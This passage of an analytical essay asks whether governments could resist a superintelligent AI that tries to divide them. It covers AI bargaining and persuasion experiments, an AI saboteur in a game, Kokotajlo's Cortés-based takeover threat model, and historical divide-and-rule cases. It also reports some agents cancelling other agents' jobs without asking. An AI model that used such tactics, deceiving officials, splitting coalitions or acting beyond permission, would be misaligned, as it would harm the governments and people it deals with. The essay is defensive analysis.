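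The voting rule causes part of the difficulty. Since the saboteur can always vote no, all four honest agents have to agree. They accepted one another's proposals only 48% to 60% of the time, partly because some were holding out for better terms. If each of the three honest agents who didn't make a proposal accepts it 55% of the time, independently of the others, all three accept it 17% of the time. If a fifth honest agent took the saboteur's place, only three of the other four agents would have to accept the proposal, and it would pass 39% of the time.

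Some honest agents also took the saboteur's refusal as proof that a deal was already lost and voted against it themselves, much as players in a stag hunt fail to cooperate because they expect others not to.

An explicit instruction on how to use the scores when making proposals and voting did help. With this instruction, Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement more often than it did without any scores. In the version with the largest gain, its agreement rate rose from 45.5% to 68.5%. The instruction had no significant effect when the scores were random. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged trustworthiness more accurately than Grok but benefited less.

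This suggests that governments need inspectors who can uncover side deals, and also need to agree in advance what the others will do if a member makes one, for example whether they will go ahead without that member.

### Learning what others will accept

An agent that knows the lowest payment each party would accept can divide them more cheaply. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, studied a game in which three players trade coloured chips and have to work out how much the others value them. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, from 10 cents to $1. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, they gain 70 cents between them when the first trades it to the second.

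The researchers had 216 people play in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of AI models and groups of specialised programs. The programs tracked the values each opponent might have and ruled some out whenever an opponent accepted or refused a trade. They then proposed whichever trade had the highest expected gain for themselves.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible total gain, and AI models up to 62%. The specialised programs achieved between 74% and 80% across all versions, even though their opponents often turned down their greedy proposals. A program lost one turn with each refusal but learned more about what the other side wanted. The AI models made generous offers that other AI models usually accepted.

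The study never had people play against AI, so it can't show whether the programs would have got better terms from people. They might have done worse, because people often turn down offers that seem unfair, as the Copenhagen buyers did. The AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also date from May 2024. The most relevant result for a superintelligent agent is that careful inference from refusals worked better than anything the people or general-purpose models did.

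### Persuading people

The best evidence that AI outperforms humans at a skill useful in bargaining comes from studies of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

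| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| **Random members of the public** | 4.7 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 |
| **Top performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 |
| **AI models** | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

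The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

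A government could partly protect itself by accepting only short written offers and taking time to check them. That would be harder if the AI set a short deadline or talked to hundreds of officials at once.

The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

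Changes of this size could matter in bargaining. In the stag hunt, a hunter will cooperate only if he is more than 75% sure that the other hunter will too. A hunter who was 85% sure would stop cooperating if an AI lowered that figure by 13 points. However, these experiments measured opinions about policy, and people's trust in an ally they know well may be harder to change. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, and officials would usually be well informed.

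When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This fading would protect a government that could still change its mind, but not one that had already approved data centres that no human can switch off.

An AI may have more trouble persuading people who did not come to hear its arguments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli,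 2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

Governments bargaining with an AI would be closer to the people in the open conversation, since they would have to read its offers and would probably reply. They would know that it had its own aims, but the evidence is mixed on whether knowing this helps. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs about as well when they knew it would try to persuade them as when they didn't. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that on British policy issues, disclosing the intent to persuade made an AI less persuasive.

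### Advantages that these tests leave out

These studies measure persuasion fairly directly, and the games give some idea of how well models can lie and manage several alliances. They reveal much less about the other advantages Shulman expects a superintelligent agent to have. In *Cooperate to Compete*, a player can start only one conversation per turn, so the game can't measure what many copies could achieve by negotiating at the same time and sharing what they learned. All players also have the same kinds of troops to offer, so none can offer anything the others can't match.

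The games don't test commitment either, because no player can make a binding promise. O'Neill and colleagues suggest adding penalties for breaking deals. Patience hardly matters in a game that ends after a fixed number of turns or when someone wins. The models also get no information about their opponents beyond what happens in the game.

Above all, none of these tests has several people facing one AI that is trying to divide them. In *Cooperate to Compete*, one human faces three AI players, who also compete with one another. Researchers could come much closer to such a test by repeating Cason and Mui's experiment with an AI as the leader and letting it write privately to each of the other two players. They could then see whether talking freely with each other still led those two to resist most thefts.

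Developers have since released stronger models than any in these tests. Current models can probably do better in these games than the results suggest, although they might also be more honest or more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro only matched a group of students and faculty, but that is little reassurance about current models, let alone a superintelligent one.

### When one agent serves everyone

A single agent that deals with everyone can also help them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving a whole group with a separate agent for each person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget of computing time too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't.

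The separate Claude agents rarely fought over the budget, but many did nothing. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Some other models often cancelled or cut back another agent's jobs without asking. The single agent also did better at planning group orders and bookings, scheduling urgent patients at a clinic and deciding which software changes to release first.

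Governments that each relied on their own AI adviser might have similar trouble acting together, even without an opponent trying to divide them. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found that older models also had difficulty forming lasting groups. With ordinary prompts, agents settled into groups that none of them wanted to leave only 42% of the time. Prompting them to work through the decision step by step raised this to 73%.

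Fairly simple changes also helped in *Worse Together*. Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. Teams of 4 and 8 then did better than the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions to every Opus 5 agent raised the success rate from about 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. Separate agents in the clinic could also manage quite well without messages, probably because they shared a calendar and patient notes. Governments might similarly benefit from a shared register of every offer the AI had made to any of them.

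The single agent in these tests had no aims of its own, so it had no reason to exploit the people it served. It did well because it saw every request and could decide between them. An AI with its own aims could use the same position to learn what each party wanted and play the parties off against one another. A team leader limited to giving advice poses less risk, because each party keeps its own agent and can refuse the advice.

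## Historical cases of one party dividing many

Players in experiments and computer games have little to lose, but cities and governments have sometimes had to choose between a separate deal and a common front with their independence or much of their trade at stake. This happened in the conquest of Mexico and in the American tariff talks of 2025 and 2026. They faced the same choice, with less at stake, when Amazon searched for a second headquarters. In all three episodes one party dealt separately with many, so the cases are better evidence of how parties become divided than of how often it happens.

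### Tlaxcala's choice

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, as Kokotajlo recounts in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He hoped to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. On his way inland he came to Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had stayed independent despite being surrounded by Aztec territory. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* describes the Tlaxcalans as worn down by constant war and so isolated that they had no salt or cotton.

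The Tlaxcalans at first fought the Spaniards and were winning. The historian Ross Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, estimates that they killed almost 20% of Cortés's men and wounded nearly all the rest. He thinks Cortés would inevitably have lost if the war had gone on. But the Tlaxcalans were also losing many men, and their rulers saw that Spanish guns and horses could break up an enemy formation, which was very hard to do with ordinary Mexican weapons. Tlaxcala's position against the Aztecs was hopeless in the long run. A few hundred Spaniards fighting beside a large Tlaxcalan army might change that, so the rulers made peace and offered an alliance.

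Tlaxcala was divided on this, and its two strongest provinces were rivals. One controlled the main market and the other controlled the army, whose commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to keep fighting. Victory would have raised his standing, while peace would raise that of his rival, Maxixcatl. The council told Xicotencatl four times to stop, but he gave in only after the troops of Maxixcatl's province and of an allied city had gone home. An AI bargaining with a government would likewise be bargaining with that government's factions, and one faction might want a deal mainly because another opposed it.

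The alliance soon brought Tlaxcala a visible benefit. The nearby city of Cholula had switched to the Aztec side a year or two earlier. Cortés marched there, massacred its nobles and installed a new ruler, and the city changed sides again. The Spaniards said they had uncovered a plot. Hassig finds no good evidence of one and thinks the Tlaxcalans prompted the attack, partly to test whether the Spaniards were really against the Aztecs. Shulman's AI would win trust in much the same way, by giving its allies benefits they could see.

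Cortés exploited an existing quarrel between the Tlaxcalans and Moctezuma. In a letter to Charles V, reproduced in Fitch (2004), he describes how the Tlaxcalans warned him against Moctezuma's envoys. He was pleased to find the two sides at odds, thanked each of them in private, and let each think he trusted it more than the other. He fits Simmel's description of a third party who profits from a quarrel between others, and he used a little deception to keep it going.

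### An Aztec counteroffer

In the summer of 1520, the people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove the Spaniards out. More than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans had died by the time Cortés got back to Tlaxcala, and he could not continue without its help. According to Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions*, the new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac, then offered to end the trade embargo if Tlaxcala broke with the Spaniards and joined him.

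Tlaxcala was now pivotal, and its leaders debated what to do. Xicotencatl argued against the Spaniards and lost. The council renewed the alliance but now demanded a larger share of the gains and lordship over several cities, including Cholula. A pivotal party does roughly the same in the model of the three governments. The agent in that model delivers its side of the deal immediately, though, while Cortés was to deliver his after the victory, when he would need Tlaxcala much less.

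An Aztec promise was not obviously safer than a Spanish one, since the Aztecs could have restored the embargo once the Spaniards had gone. In Cortés's account, also in Fitch's collection, the Tlaxcalan leaders speak of sons and brothers who had died in his service and of older injuries from the Aztecs. Cortés had a motive to exaggerate their loyalty, but their hatred of the Aztecs was real enough. The Tlaxcalans had to decide which of two untrustworthy neighbours to believe, and they knew the Aztecs much better.

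Hassig argues that the peoples of Mexico did not unite against the Spaniards because none of them saw the war as a common struggle. There were Tlaxcalan interests and Aztec interests, but no shared "Indian" interest to betray. The archaeologist David Carballo gives a second reason in Learn's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the peoples they defeated and otherwise left them alone. The Tlaxcalans probably took the Spaniards for another such force, and did not expect an ally that would try to change their religion and settle on their land. Governments could make the same mistake with an AI if they assumed it wanted what a foreign power usually wants.

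### What the allies got

Less than 1% of the attackers in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, which began in May 1521, were Spaniards, according to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021). Most of the others were Nahuas, like the Aztecs, and most of these Nahuas had been subjects of the empire they were attacking. The allies' support depended on who seemed to be winning. When the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in late June, tens of thousands of allies went home. They came back in July, once the defenders were retreating. An AI whose human allies behaved this way might lose many of them after one visible defeat, which is a reason for governments to resist early and in public.

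Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged before the siege, supposedly for desertion, although other allies left the war without punishment. Hassig thinks the real reason was political. By then Cortés had a new ally in the city of Texcoco, and the Tlaxcalans had finished preparing the timber for his ships, so he could risk offending some of them.

Tlaxcala did get rewards. *La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España* (Díaz Serrano, 2012) lists those of 1535, which included a coat of arms, the title of "very loyal city" and a guarantee that Tlaxcala would always belong directly to the crown. The guarantee spared it the *encomienda*, which gave individual Spaniards the right to a town's tribute and labour. But the population collapsed, Spanish ranchers moved onto Tlaxcalan land, and several nobles died in a campaign by friars against the old religion, including some who had fought beside the Spaniards.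 The city council kept asking the king for help. In 1552 it planned to send him a painted record of the wars Tlaxcala had fought for Spain, but the delegation never left.

Other allies fared worse. In its *Letter to the King of Spain* (1560), the Council of Huejotzingo protested that royal officials now demanded 14,800 pesos a year, about seven times what the city had been paying. It reminded the king that it had fed the Spaniards, carried their wounded and supplied wood for their ships. It also told him that the Tlaxcalans had fought badly and often run away. The appeal failed, and forty years after the first alliance, the two neighbours were still competing for the favour of the Spaniards, who had used them both.

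Huejotzingo, which by its own account had paid tribute to no one before the Spaniards came, was clearly worse off than if everyone had refused Cortés. It is less clear whether Tlaxcala was. If everyone had fought Cortés in 1519, he would almost certainly have failed, but Tlaxcala would still have faced the Aztecs, and other Spaniards would probably have come later and brought smallpox.

### The conquest as a precedent for AI

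In 2020, Kokotajlo used this history to argue that a fairly weak AI might take over the world. Cortés began with a tiny share of the resources in Mexico, knew very little about the country, and had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him. His technology and diplomacy were better than his opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, in which the advisers end up really ruling the winning side.

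Kokotajlo adds two other conquerors to show that Cortés was not a fluke. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. All three found local allies. Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors were better at diplomacy because they had practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, for example, while the people they met in America had no experience of such visitors. He warns that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

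Smallpox is the most obvious objection. It reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed both Cuitláhuac and Maxixcatl. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* attributes the fall of the empire to rebellious Indigenous groups and European diseases, not to European superiority. After readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Kokotajlo's best evidence is Afonso's success, because neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But Afonso wanted only to hold certain ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire.

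Historians also object that the allies were using Cortés as much as he was using them. Carballo says that Native peoples were coaching him "all the time", and Hassig describes the Spaniards as newcomers whom local rulers drew into their own older struggles. This weakens the claim that Cortés won by cunning, but Kokotajlo points out that if the conquerors had no special advantage in skill, an AI might not need one either. The allies achieved their immediate aim of defeating the Aztecs but still ended up under Spanish rule.

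A third objection is that the conquest was slow. In August 1521 only about a thousand Spaniards were at Tenochtitlan, and Texcoco and Tlaxcala seemed likely to become the leading powers in the region. Spanish campaigns in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years, and some Maya city-states held out until the end of the 17th century. Their long resistance suggests that being divided is not always a weakness, because an invader can seize an emperor and his capital but may have to defeat small independent states one at a time.

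The Mexicans may have lost their last good chance to expel the Spaniards long before Spain controlled the country, and the date they lost it is the important one for the comparison with AI. They seem to have had at least a few months after the siege, and perhaps years, but they did not use them. Governments might have less time, because an AI could copy itself much faster than Spain could send ships. But unlike the Tlaxcalans, governments can talk to one another instantly and know how the Spanish conquest turned out.

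### Amazon's second headquarters

In September 2017, Amazon announced that it would invest more than $5 billion in a second headquarters with up to 50,000 jobs, and it gave interested places until October to submit proposals. Fortune (2017) reported bids from 54 states, provinces, districts and territories in the United States, Canada and Mexico. According to Detrick (2018), 238 cities were candidates.

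Maryland pledged Amazon $8.5 billion, and New Jersey pledged $7 billion for a site in Newark, WRAL TechWire reported. Columbus was ready to waive property taxes for 15 years, and Chicago was ready to let Amazon keep at least half of the income tax its employees would pay. Fresno proposed to give the company joint control over how the city spent Amazon's taxes. Nonprofit Quarterly, which describes these offers, also cites an estimate that American cities and states spend about $90 billion a year to attract companies.

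The first round of bidding for Amazon's HQ2 was fairly open, but Amazon then chose 20 finalists and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. Laursen (2018), in *What Incentives Has Your City Offered Amazon In Its HQ2 Bid?*, found that even city officials in Indianapolis, Austin and Montgomery County, Maryland, did not know what was in the bids. Most of the bids were still secret weeks after Amazon announced its decision, according to MuckRock's *America Bids on Amazon*. Amazon could compare every offer, while each city had little information to judge whether it was bidding too much.

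In November 2018, Amazon split its second headquarters between New York and Northern Virginia. It expected more than $2 billion in tax incentives from the two, The Texas Tribune (2018) reported. If the two sites had created the promised 50,000 jobs, the incentives would have come to a little over $40,000 a job, compared with $140,000 in New Jersey's bid and $170,000 in Maryland's.

The bidding models can explain why Amazon turned down the largest offers. In a menu auction, the agent weighs the bids alongside its own preferences among the outcomes. Suppose New York's workforce was worth $6 billion more to Amazon than Newark's. New York could then beat a $7 billion offer from Newark with just over $1 billion, but without any rivals it could have offered next to nothing. Newark's bid raises New York's offer even though Amazon turns it down. It is unclear how much the losing bids raised New York's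 actual offer. Brookings notes that the offer used existing state and city programmes, so Amazon might have received much the same amount without a contest.

The cities had little chance to unite because there were hundreds of them in three countries, they had only weeks to prepare, and each would have gained if the others had stayed out. A truce is easier between two neighbours, such as Kansas and Missouri. Local leaders may not have wanted a truce either. The president of the Dallas chamber of commerce called the search a win for the region "regardless of the outcome", because being a finalist had made it better known. If officials benefit from bidding, they may keep doing it even when their city loses.

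A city that refused to bid for Amazon's jobs risked only missing out on them, which would have left it no worse off than before. The cities therefore resemble the governments competing for an AI's research programme, which make a poor bargain but are not exploited. Together, the cities gave away money for jobs that Amazon intended to create somewhere anyway. More than 200 of them also paid to prepare bids that won nothing.

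CBS News' *How will Amazon use the data it got from cities* points out that Amazon also learned how far each city would go to attract it, which it could use the next time it wanted to expand. An AI could hold a contest among governments solely to learn what each was willing to give up, and it would learn this even if it never awarded the prize.

Secrecy also hurt Amazon, which later abandoned the New York project. Everything PR, a public relations site, says Amazon withdrew because the incentives were so large that they became politically impossible to defend once the public could see them. Citizens can protect a government from a bad deal in this way only if they learn of the deal while the government can still withdraw.

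Amazon differs from a superintelligent agent mainly in that it could do little to harm the losing bidders. It had to obey the law wherever it built, and a headquarters in Virginia did not threaten Dallas. An AI auctioning a weapon or a decisive technological lead could get far higher bids, because each government would also be bidding to keep the prize from its rivals.

### The American tariff talks

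In April 2025, President Donald Trump announced a 10% tariff on all imported goods and higher rates for 60 countries. More than 20 trading partners responded by opening their markets to American products or making trade deals, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). The United States is the single agent here, and the governments that wanted lower rates are the parties.

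The US government says it aims to rebuild American industry, bring home critical supply chains and create well-paid jobs. The Office of the US Trade Representative argues in a fact sheet that other countries' excess factory capacity makes these aims harder to achieve. Jamieson Greer, who heads the office, told CNBC that the United States should produce more of what it consumes (Moran, 2026, *US to impose new tariffs on China, 13 other trading partners*). Earlier Democratic administrations also saw excess capacity as a major problem. China calls it a "false issue", and India and Japan deny contributing to it. Washington also objects to different practices in different countries, which gives it a reason for separate talks unrelated to dividing them.

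The resulting deals vary considerably. The table shows what some partners have promised or offered, and the tariff rates that Washington proposed on November 25, 2026. The figures come mainly from The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), and *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026).

| Partner | Promised or offered | Rate if the deal or talks succeed | Rate if they fail |
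|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | $550 billion of investment | 15% | 20% |
| **South Korea** | $350 billion of investment | 15% | 25% |
| **Taiwan** | $250 billion of investment and $250 billion in credit guarantees | 15% | 25% |
| **Vietnam** | buying more American goods | 20% | 35% |
| **China** | rare earth exports, soybean purchases, action against fentanyl | 20% plus older duties | 40% plus older duties |

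China won a truce by retaliating. It had leverage because American manufacturers depend on its rare earth minerals. In the autumn of 2025, it agreed to allow exports of these minerals again, and the United States halved one set of tariffs, which lowered the average tariff on Chinese goods to about 47%, according to Mondaq's *Trump Tariff Tracker* (2025). China still faces the highest rates.

Brazil has not received similar tariff relief. In July 2026, Washington put a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods. In November it proposed extending a 10% tariff to Brazilian aircraft, citing stalled talks and what it called retaliatory legal measures. Greer says Brazil has made no meaningful progress on practices that harm Americans. Whatever Washington's reasons, other governments can see that holding out may lead to higher tariffs.

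### Why the partners did not respond jointly

The partners shared an interest in low tariffs, but each also had an interest in paying less than its competitors. Suppose two countries sell similar clothes to the United States. Each earns 6 if both pay the full tariff and 7 if both get a lower rate. If only one gets the lower rate, it takes customers from the other and earns 9, while the other earns 3. To get the lower rate, a country must make a deal that includes concessions worth 2. The table shows one country's earnings minus any concessions.

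| | The other has no deal | The other has a deal |
|---|---|---|
| **It makes a deal** | 7 | 5 |
| **It refuses** | 6 | 3 |

Each country does better by making a deal, whatever the other does, so both make one and end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would have had if both had refused. This is the case of substitute exports in *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities*. If the concessions cost 0.5 instead of 2, both countries would end up with 6.5 and be better off than if both had refused. It is hard to tell which cost is closer to the truth for Japan or South Korea, partly because some of the promised investments may turn out to be profitable.

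Joint retaliation would have been even harder. A government that retaliated would have raised prices for its own consumers and risked a higher American tariff, while the others would have shared any benefit. Some deals also tied partners more closely to the United States. Malaysia and Cambodia, for example, made commitments on export controls and on preventing other countries from evading tariffs.

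### The court ruling and what followed

Relief came from the US Supreme Court, which ruled on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers law behind the 2025 tariffs does not authorise a president to impose them (EY, 2026). The day before, Indonesia had signed a deal that cut its rate from 32% to 19%. India, which had just agreed to 18%, now faced a baseline of 10%.

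A party that expects someone else to remove a threat has a reason to delay, but waiting would have gained the partners only a few months. The administration used another law to impose temporary tariffs, which expired after 150 days, and opened new investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The investigations have already led to tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 countries over forced labour. The November proposals, which cover 14 economies, would restore much of the rest. South Korea confirmed its first investment project, a power plant in Texas, seven months after the ruling, which suggests that it still thought its deal was worth keeping.

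As of early December 2026, the November tariffs are only proposals. The USTR will hold hearings from January 25, and China's truce expires on January 10. Washington has capped most of the proposed rates at the levels in its existing deals, which gives some protection to partners that made concessions. Greer expects a broad negotiation on excess capacity, perhaps with many countries at once, according to KJLH's *Trump admin proposes new tariffs on China, EU*. Officials do not expect retaliation, and China has objected without threatening any. The Senate's top Democrat, Chuck Schumer, says the tariffs alienate allies and pass costs to American families.

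The United States is much more constrained in bargaining than an independent AI would be. Its courts can strike down a threat, its voters can punish a president's party, and a partner that regrets a deal can reopen it with the next administration. Shulman's AI would face no such checks unless humans still controlled it. The trading partners have also kept their armies, laws and most of their trade, so they can still bargain together after a bad deal, whereas a bad deal with an AI might prevent them from doing so.

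## Historical and proposed agreements to bargain together

The countries that made separate deals over American tariffs never set up a joint negotiator. Other groups have tried to bargain together, or at least promised not to make separate deals. They include unionised workers, wartime allies, two neighbouring US states and the members of the European Union.

### Workers and their union

Under American labour law, a union that wins a majority in a workplace represents everyone in it, including those who voted against it. The employer must bargain with the union rather than with workers individually. The U.S. Supreme Court's *J. I. Case Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1944) is the leading case on how this affects workers' individual contracts.

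From 1937, the J. I. Case Company offered all workers at its plant in Rock Island, Illinois, the same one-year contract. Nobody had to sign, but about 75% did. The workers later elected a union, and the company refused to bargain over anything in the contracts until they expired. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the company had not forced anyone to sign, but held that it could not use the contracts to delay or limit collective bargaining and had to tell the workers who had signed.

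The company argued that some workers might get better terms on their own. The Court answered that special favours could do as much harm as bad terms and were "a fruitful way of interfering with organization". An employer might pay one worker more to break down a standard that protected the rest, much as Che and Spier's defendant pays one plaintiff generously so that the other has to settle for little. A union can agree to leave some matters to individual bargaining. Workers who would rather bargain alone can vote against having a union, but the majority decides whether there is one.

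This rule restrains the employer, so workers don't have to punish one another for accepting offers. It also makes many side deals pointless, because a worker who has signed away a part of the collective agreement is still entitled to that part. Violations are fairly easy to detect because an employer who offers private terms to hundreds of people leaves contracts and witnesses. In this case, the company had also defended its contracts in two circulars to the workers. The penalty is mild, usually an order to stop and to bargain, but courts can enforce it.

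The rule has lasted more than 80 years, but it protects only workers who already have a union. About a third of American workers belonged to one in the 1950s, compared with about 6% in private companies today. One of the many causes of the decline is that employers can campaign against a union before it forms. An AI would likewise find it easiest to make separate offers to governments before they had agreed to bargain together.

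No court could order a superintelligent AI to stop making offers. Governments could declare side deals void, but this would work only where the AI needed a government's continuing cooperation, such as a lease or a supply of electricity. Voiding a deal would not undo the transfer of a weapon design.

### Promises not to make a separate peace

In September 1914, Britain, France and Russia promised not to make peace separately or propose peace terms without the others' agreement. The pledge included no provision for inspectors or penalties, but the allies hardly needed inspectors to notice a completed deal, since it would be hard to hide that an army had stopped fighting.

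Germany got Russia out of the war partly by helping to replace the Russian government. In April 1917, it let Lenin, who wanted to end the war, cross German territory on his way home from exile. The government that had replaced the tsar was still keeping the 1914 promise. Lenin's Bolsheviks overthrew it that November and signed a separate peace at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918. Russia gave up territory that held about a third of its population, and Germany moved troops west to attack Britain and France. Russia's former allies sent soldiers there but could not bring it back into the war.

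The Russian army was disintegrating, so the Bolsheviks saw little to gain by fighting on. France was in a similar position in 1940, when it signed a separate armistice less than three months after promising Britain it would not. Such a pledge is weakest when a party expects to lose whatever it does. An AI could try to put a government in that position, or support a faction that had never accepted the pledge.

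Secret talks are harder to detect than a completed peace, but the other side can reveal them. In 1917, Emperor Karl of Austria-Hungary told France in a secret letter that he would support its claim to Alsace-Lorraine, which belonged to his ally Germany. The French prime minister published the letter a year later, and Karl had to tie himself more closely to Germany. An AI could record every secret conversation and threaten to expose any government that backed out of a deal.

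In January 1942, 26 governments promised not to make a separate armistice or peace with their common enemies, and the main powers kept that promise. A year later, Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender, which left Germany with little to offer. Hitler had also broken a treaty with the Soviet Union by invading it in 1941, so Stalin had reason to doubt any new promise from him. In May 1945, Germany tried to surrender in the west while still fighting the Soviets. The American commander, Dwight Eisenhower, refused and threatened to close his lines to Germans fleeing west. Germany then surrendered to all the allies.

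Even these allies suspected each other. In the spring of 1945, American and British officers met an SS general in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy. Stalin, whose officers were not there, accused his allies of negotiating behind his back. If a group of governments let one member hold exploratory talks with an AI, the others would probably become suspicious too.

The effect of the 1942 pledge is hard to judge because the Allies were winning for most of the time it was in force. The demand for unconditional surrender may be a more useful precedent. Governments could similarly rule out whole categories of deals before an AI made any offer, so that there would be no terms to negotiate.

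### The Kansas–Missouri truce

For years, companies in the Kansas City area collected subsidies for moving a few miles across the state line. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce's *Border war truce signed into law* (2019) cites an estimate that more than 10,000 jobs moved in a decade, at a cost of roughly $330 million, or $33,000 a job. In 2019, Kansas and Missouri agreed to stop paying these subsidies.

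Missouri's half of the truce, *Relocated jobs, eligibility for tax credits and financial incentives* (Missouri Revised Statutes, 2022), denied state incentives for jobs that moved to the Missouri side from three Kansas counties. It took effect only once Kansas had adopted a similar ban. If Kansas started subsidising moves again, Missouri could suspend its own ban until Kansas stopped. This is close to the Trigger strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that cooperation could resume after a breach. But a state official had to certify the breach, and the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers had to confirm it, so any one of them could block the penalty.

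Kansas's half of the truce was only an executive order to the state's commerce department. Governor Laura Kelly asked local governments to comply, according to a speech published by her office. But neither state's measure bound cities or counties, according to CSG Midwest's *Kansas and Missouri end border war over state tax incentives* (2019). Missouri's local governments could offer property tax breaks for 25 years or more, compared with 10 in Kansas. Kelly threatened to call off the truce over this difference, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Kansas Missouri truce over jobs conflict appears shaky*. Kansas City's port authority then accepted a 10-year limit, according to the newspaper's *Kansas City officials pledge to help keep border war truce*.

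The truce covered jobs but did not mention sports teams. In April 2024, voters in Jackson County, Missouri, refused to extend a sales tax that paid for the stadiums of the Chiefs, a football team, and the Royals, a baseball team. By June, Kansas legislators had approved bonds for up to 70% of the cost of new stadiums in their state. *The Chiefs and the Royals are using us* (Hanna, 2024) reported that some of these legislators thought the teams were only looking for leverage. One legislator, Jason Probst, disliked the competition for teams but reasoned like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, voting for the plan because a state that opted out would "lose every time".

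Missouri legislators tried to extend the truce in 2025. The Missouri House's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill No. 1350* would have treated subsidies for sports teams as a breach and extended the law to 2035. Another proposal would have removed the expiry date. Both chambers passed bills that included this change, but they did not agree on a single text before the session ended, the Show-Me Institute reported. The law expired that August. By then, Missouri had approved its own stadium package, worth just under $1.5 billion over 30 years.

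The Chiefs chose Kansas in December 2025. The state will cover 60% of a roughly $4 billion project, and KMUW's *What will the Chiefs' move cost Kansas?* (2026) puts the likely cost to taxpayers at $3 billion to $4 billion. The Royals are staying in Missouri, which will also contribute public money, according to NBC Sports' *Royals to build a $1.9B ballpark at Crown Center*. Dozens of economic studies have found that new stadiums mostly draw spending away from other nearby businesses, so the two states were competing largely for activity the region already had.

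Missouri was also divided internally. *‘Painful day’* (Hancock and Shorman, 2025) reported that the speaker of its House blamed "very fragmented" leadership for the loss of the Chiefs. When the Royals were considering a site in a neighbouring Missouri county, a committee supporting the mayor of Kansas City secretly paid for a poll suggesting that voters there would not fund it. An agreement between governments does little to stop this kind of rivalry within one of them.

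The relocation of jobs the truce was meant to cover has since strained it. Lockton, an insurance broker, is moving its headquarters from Missouri to Leawood, Kansas, with about $125 million in tax breaks, according to Keegan, in *Lockton breaks ground on new headquarters in Leawood, Kansas*. Hammill (2026), in *We're watching these Leawood developments in 2026*, gives the figure as $152 million. Lockton will move about 1,500 existing jobs and add about 500. Kelly says this is within the rules because Kansas rewards only companies that expand as they move. If the tax breaks are for the new jobs alone, $125 million comes to about $250,000 per job.

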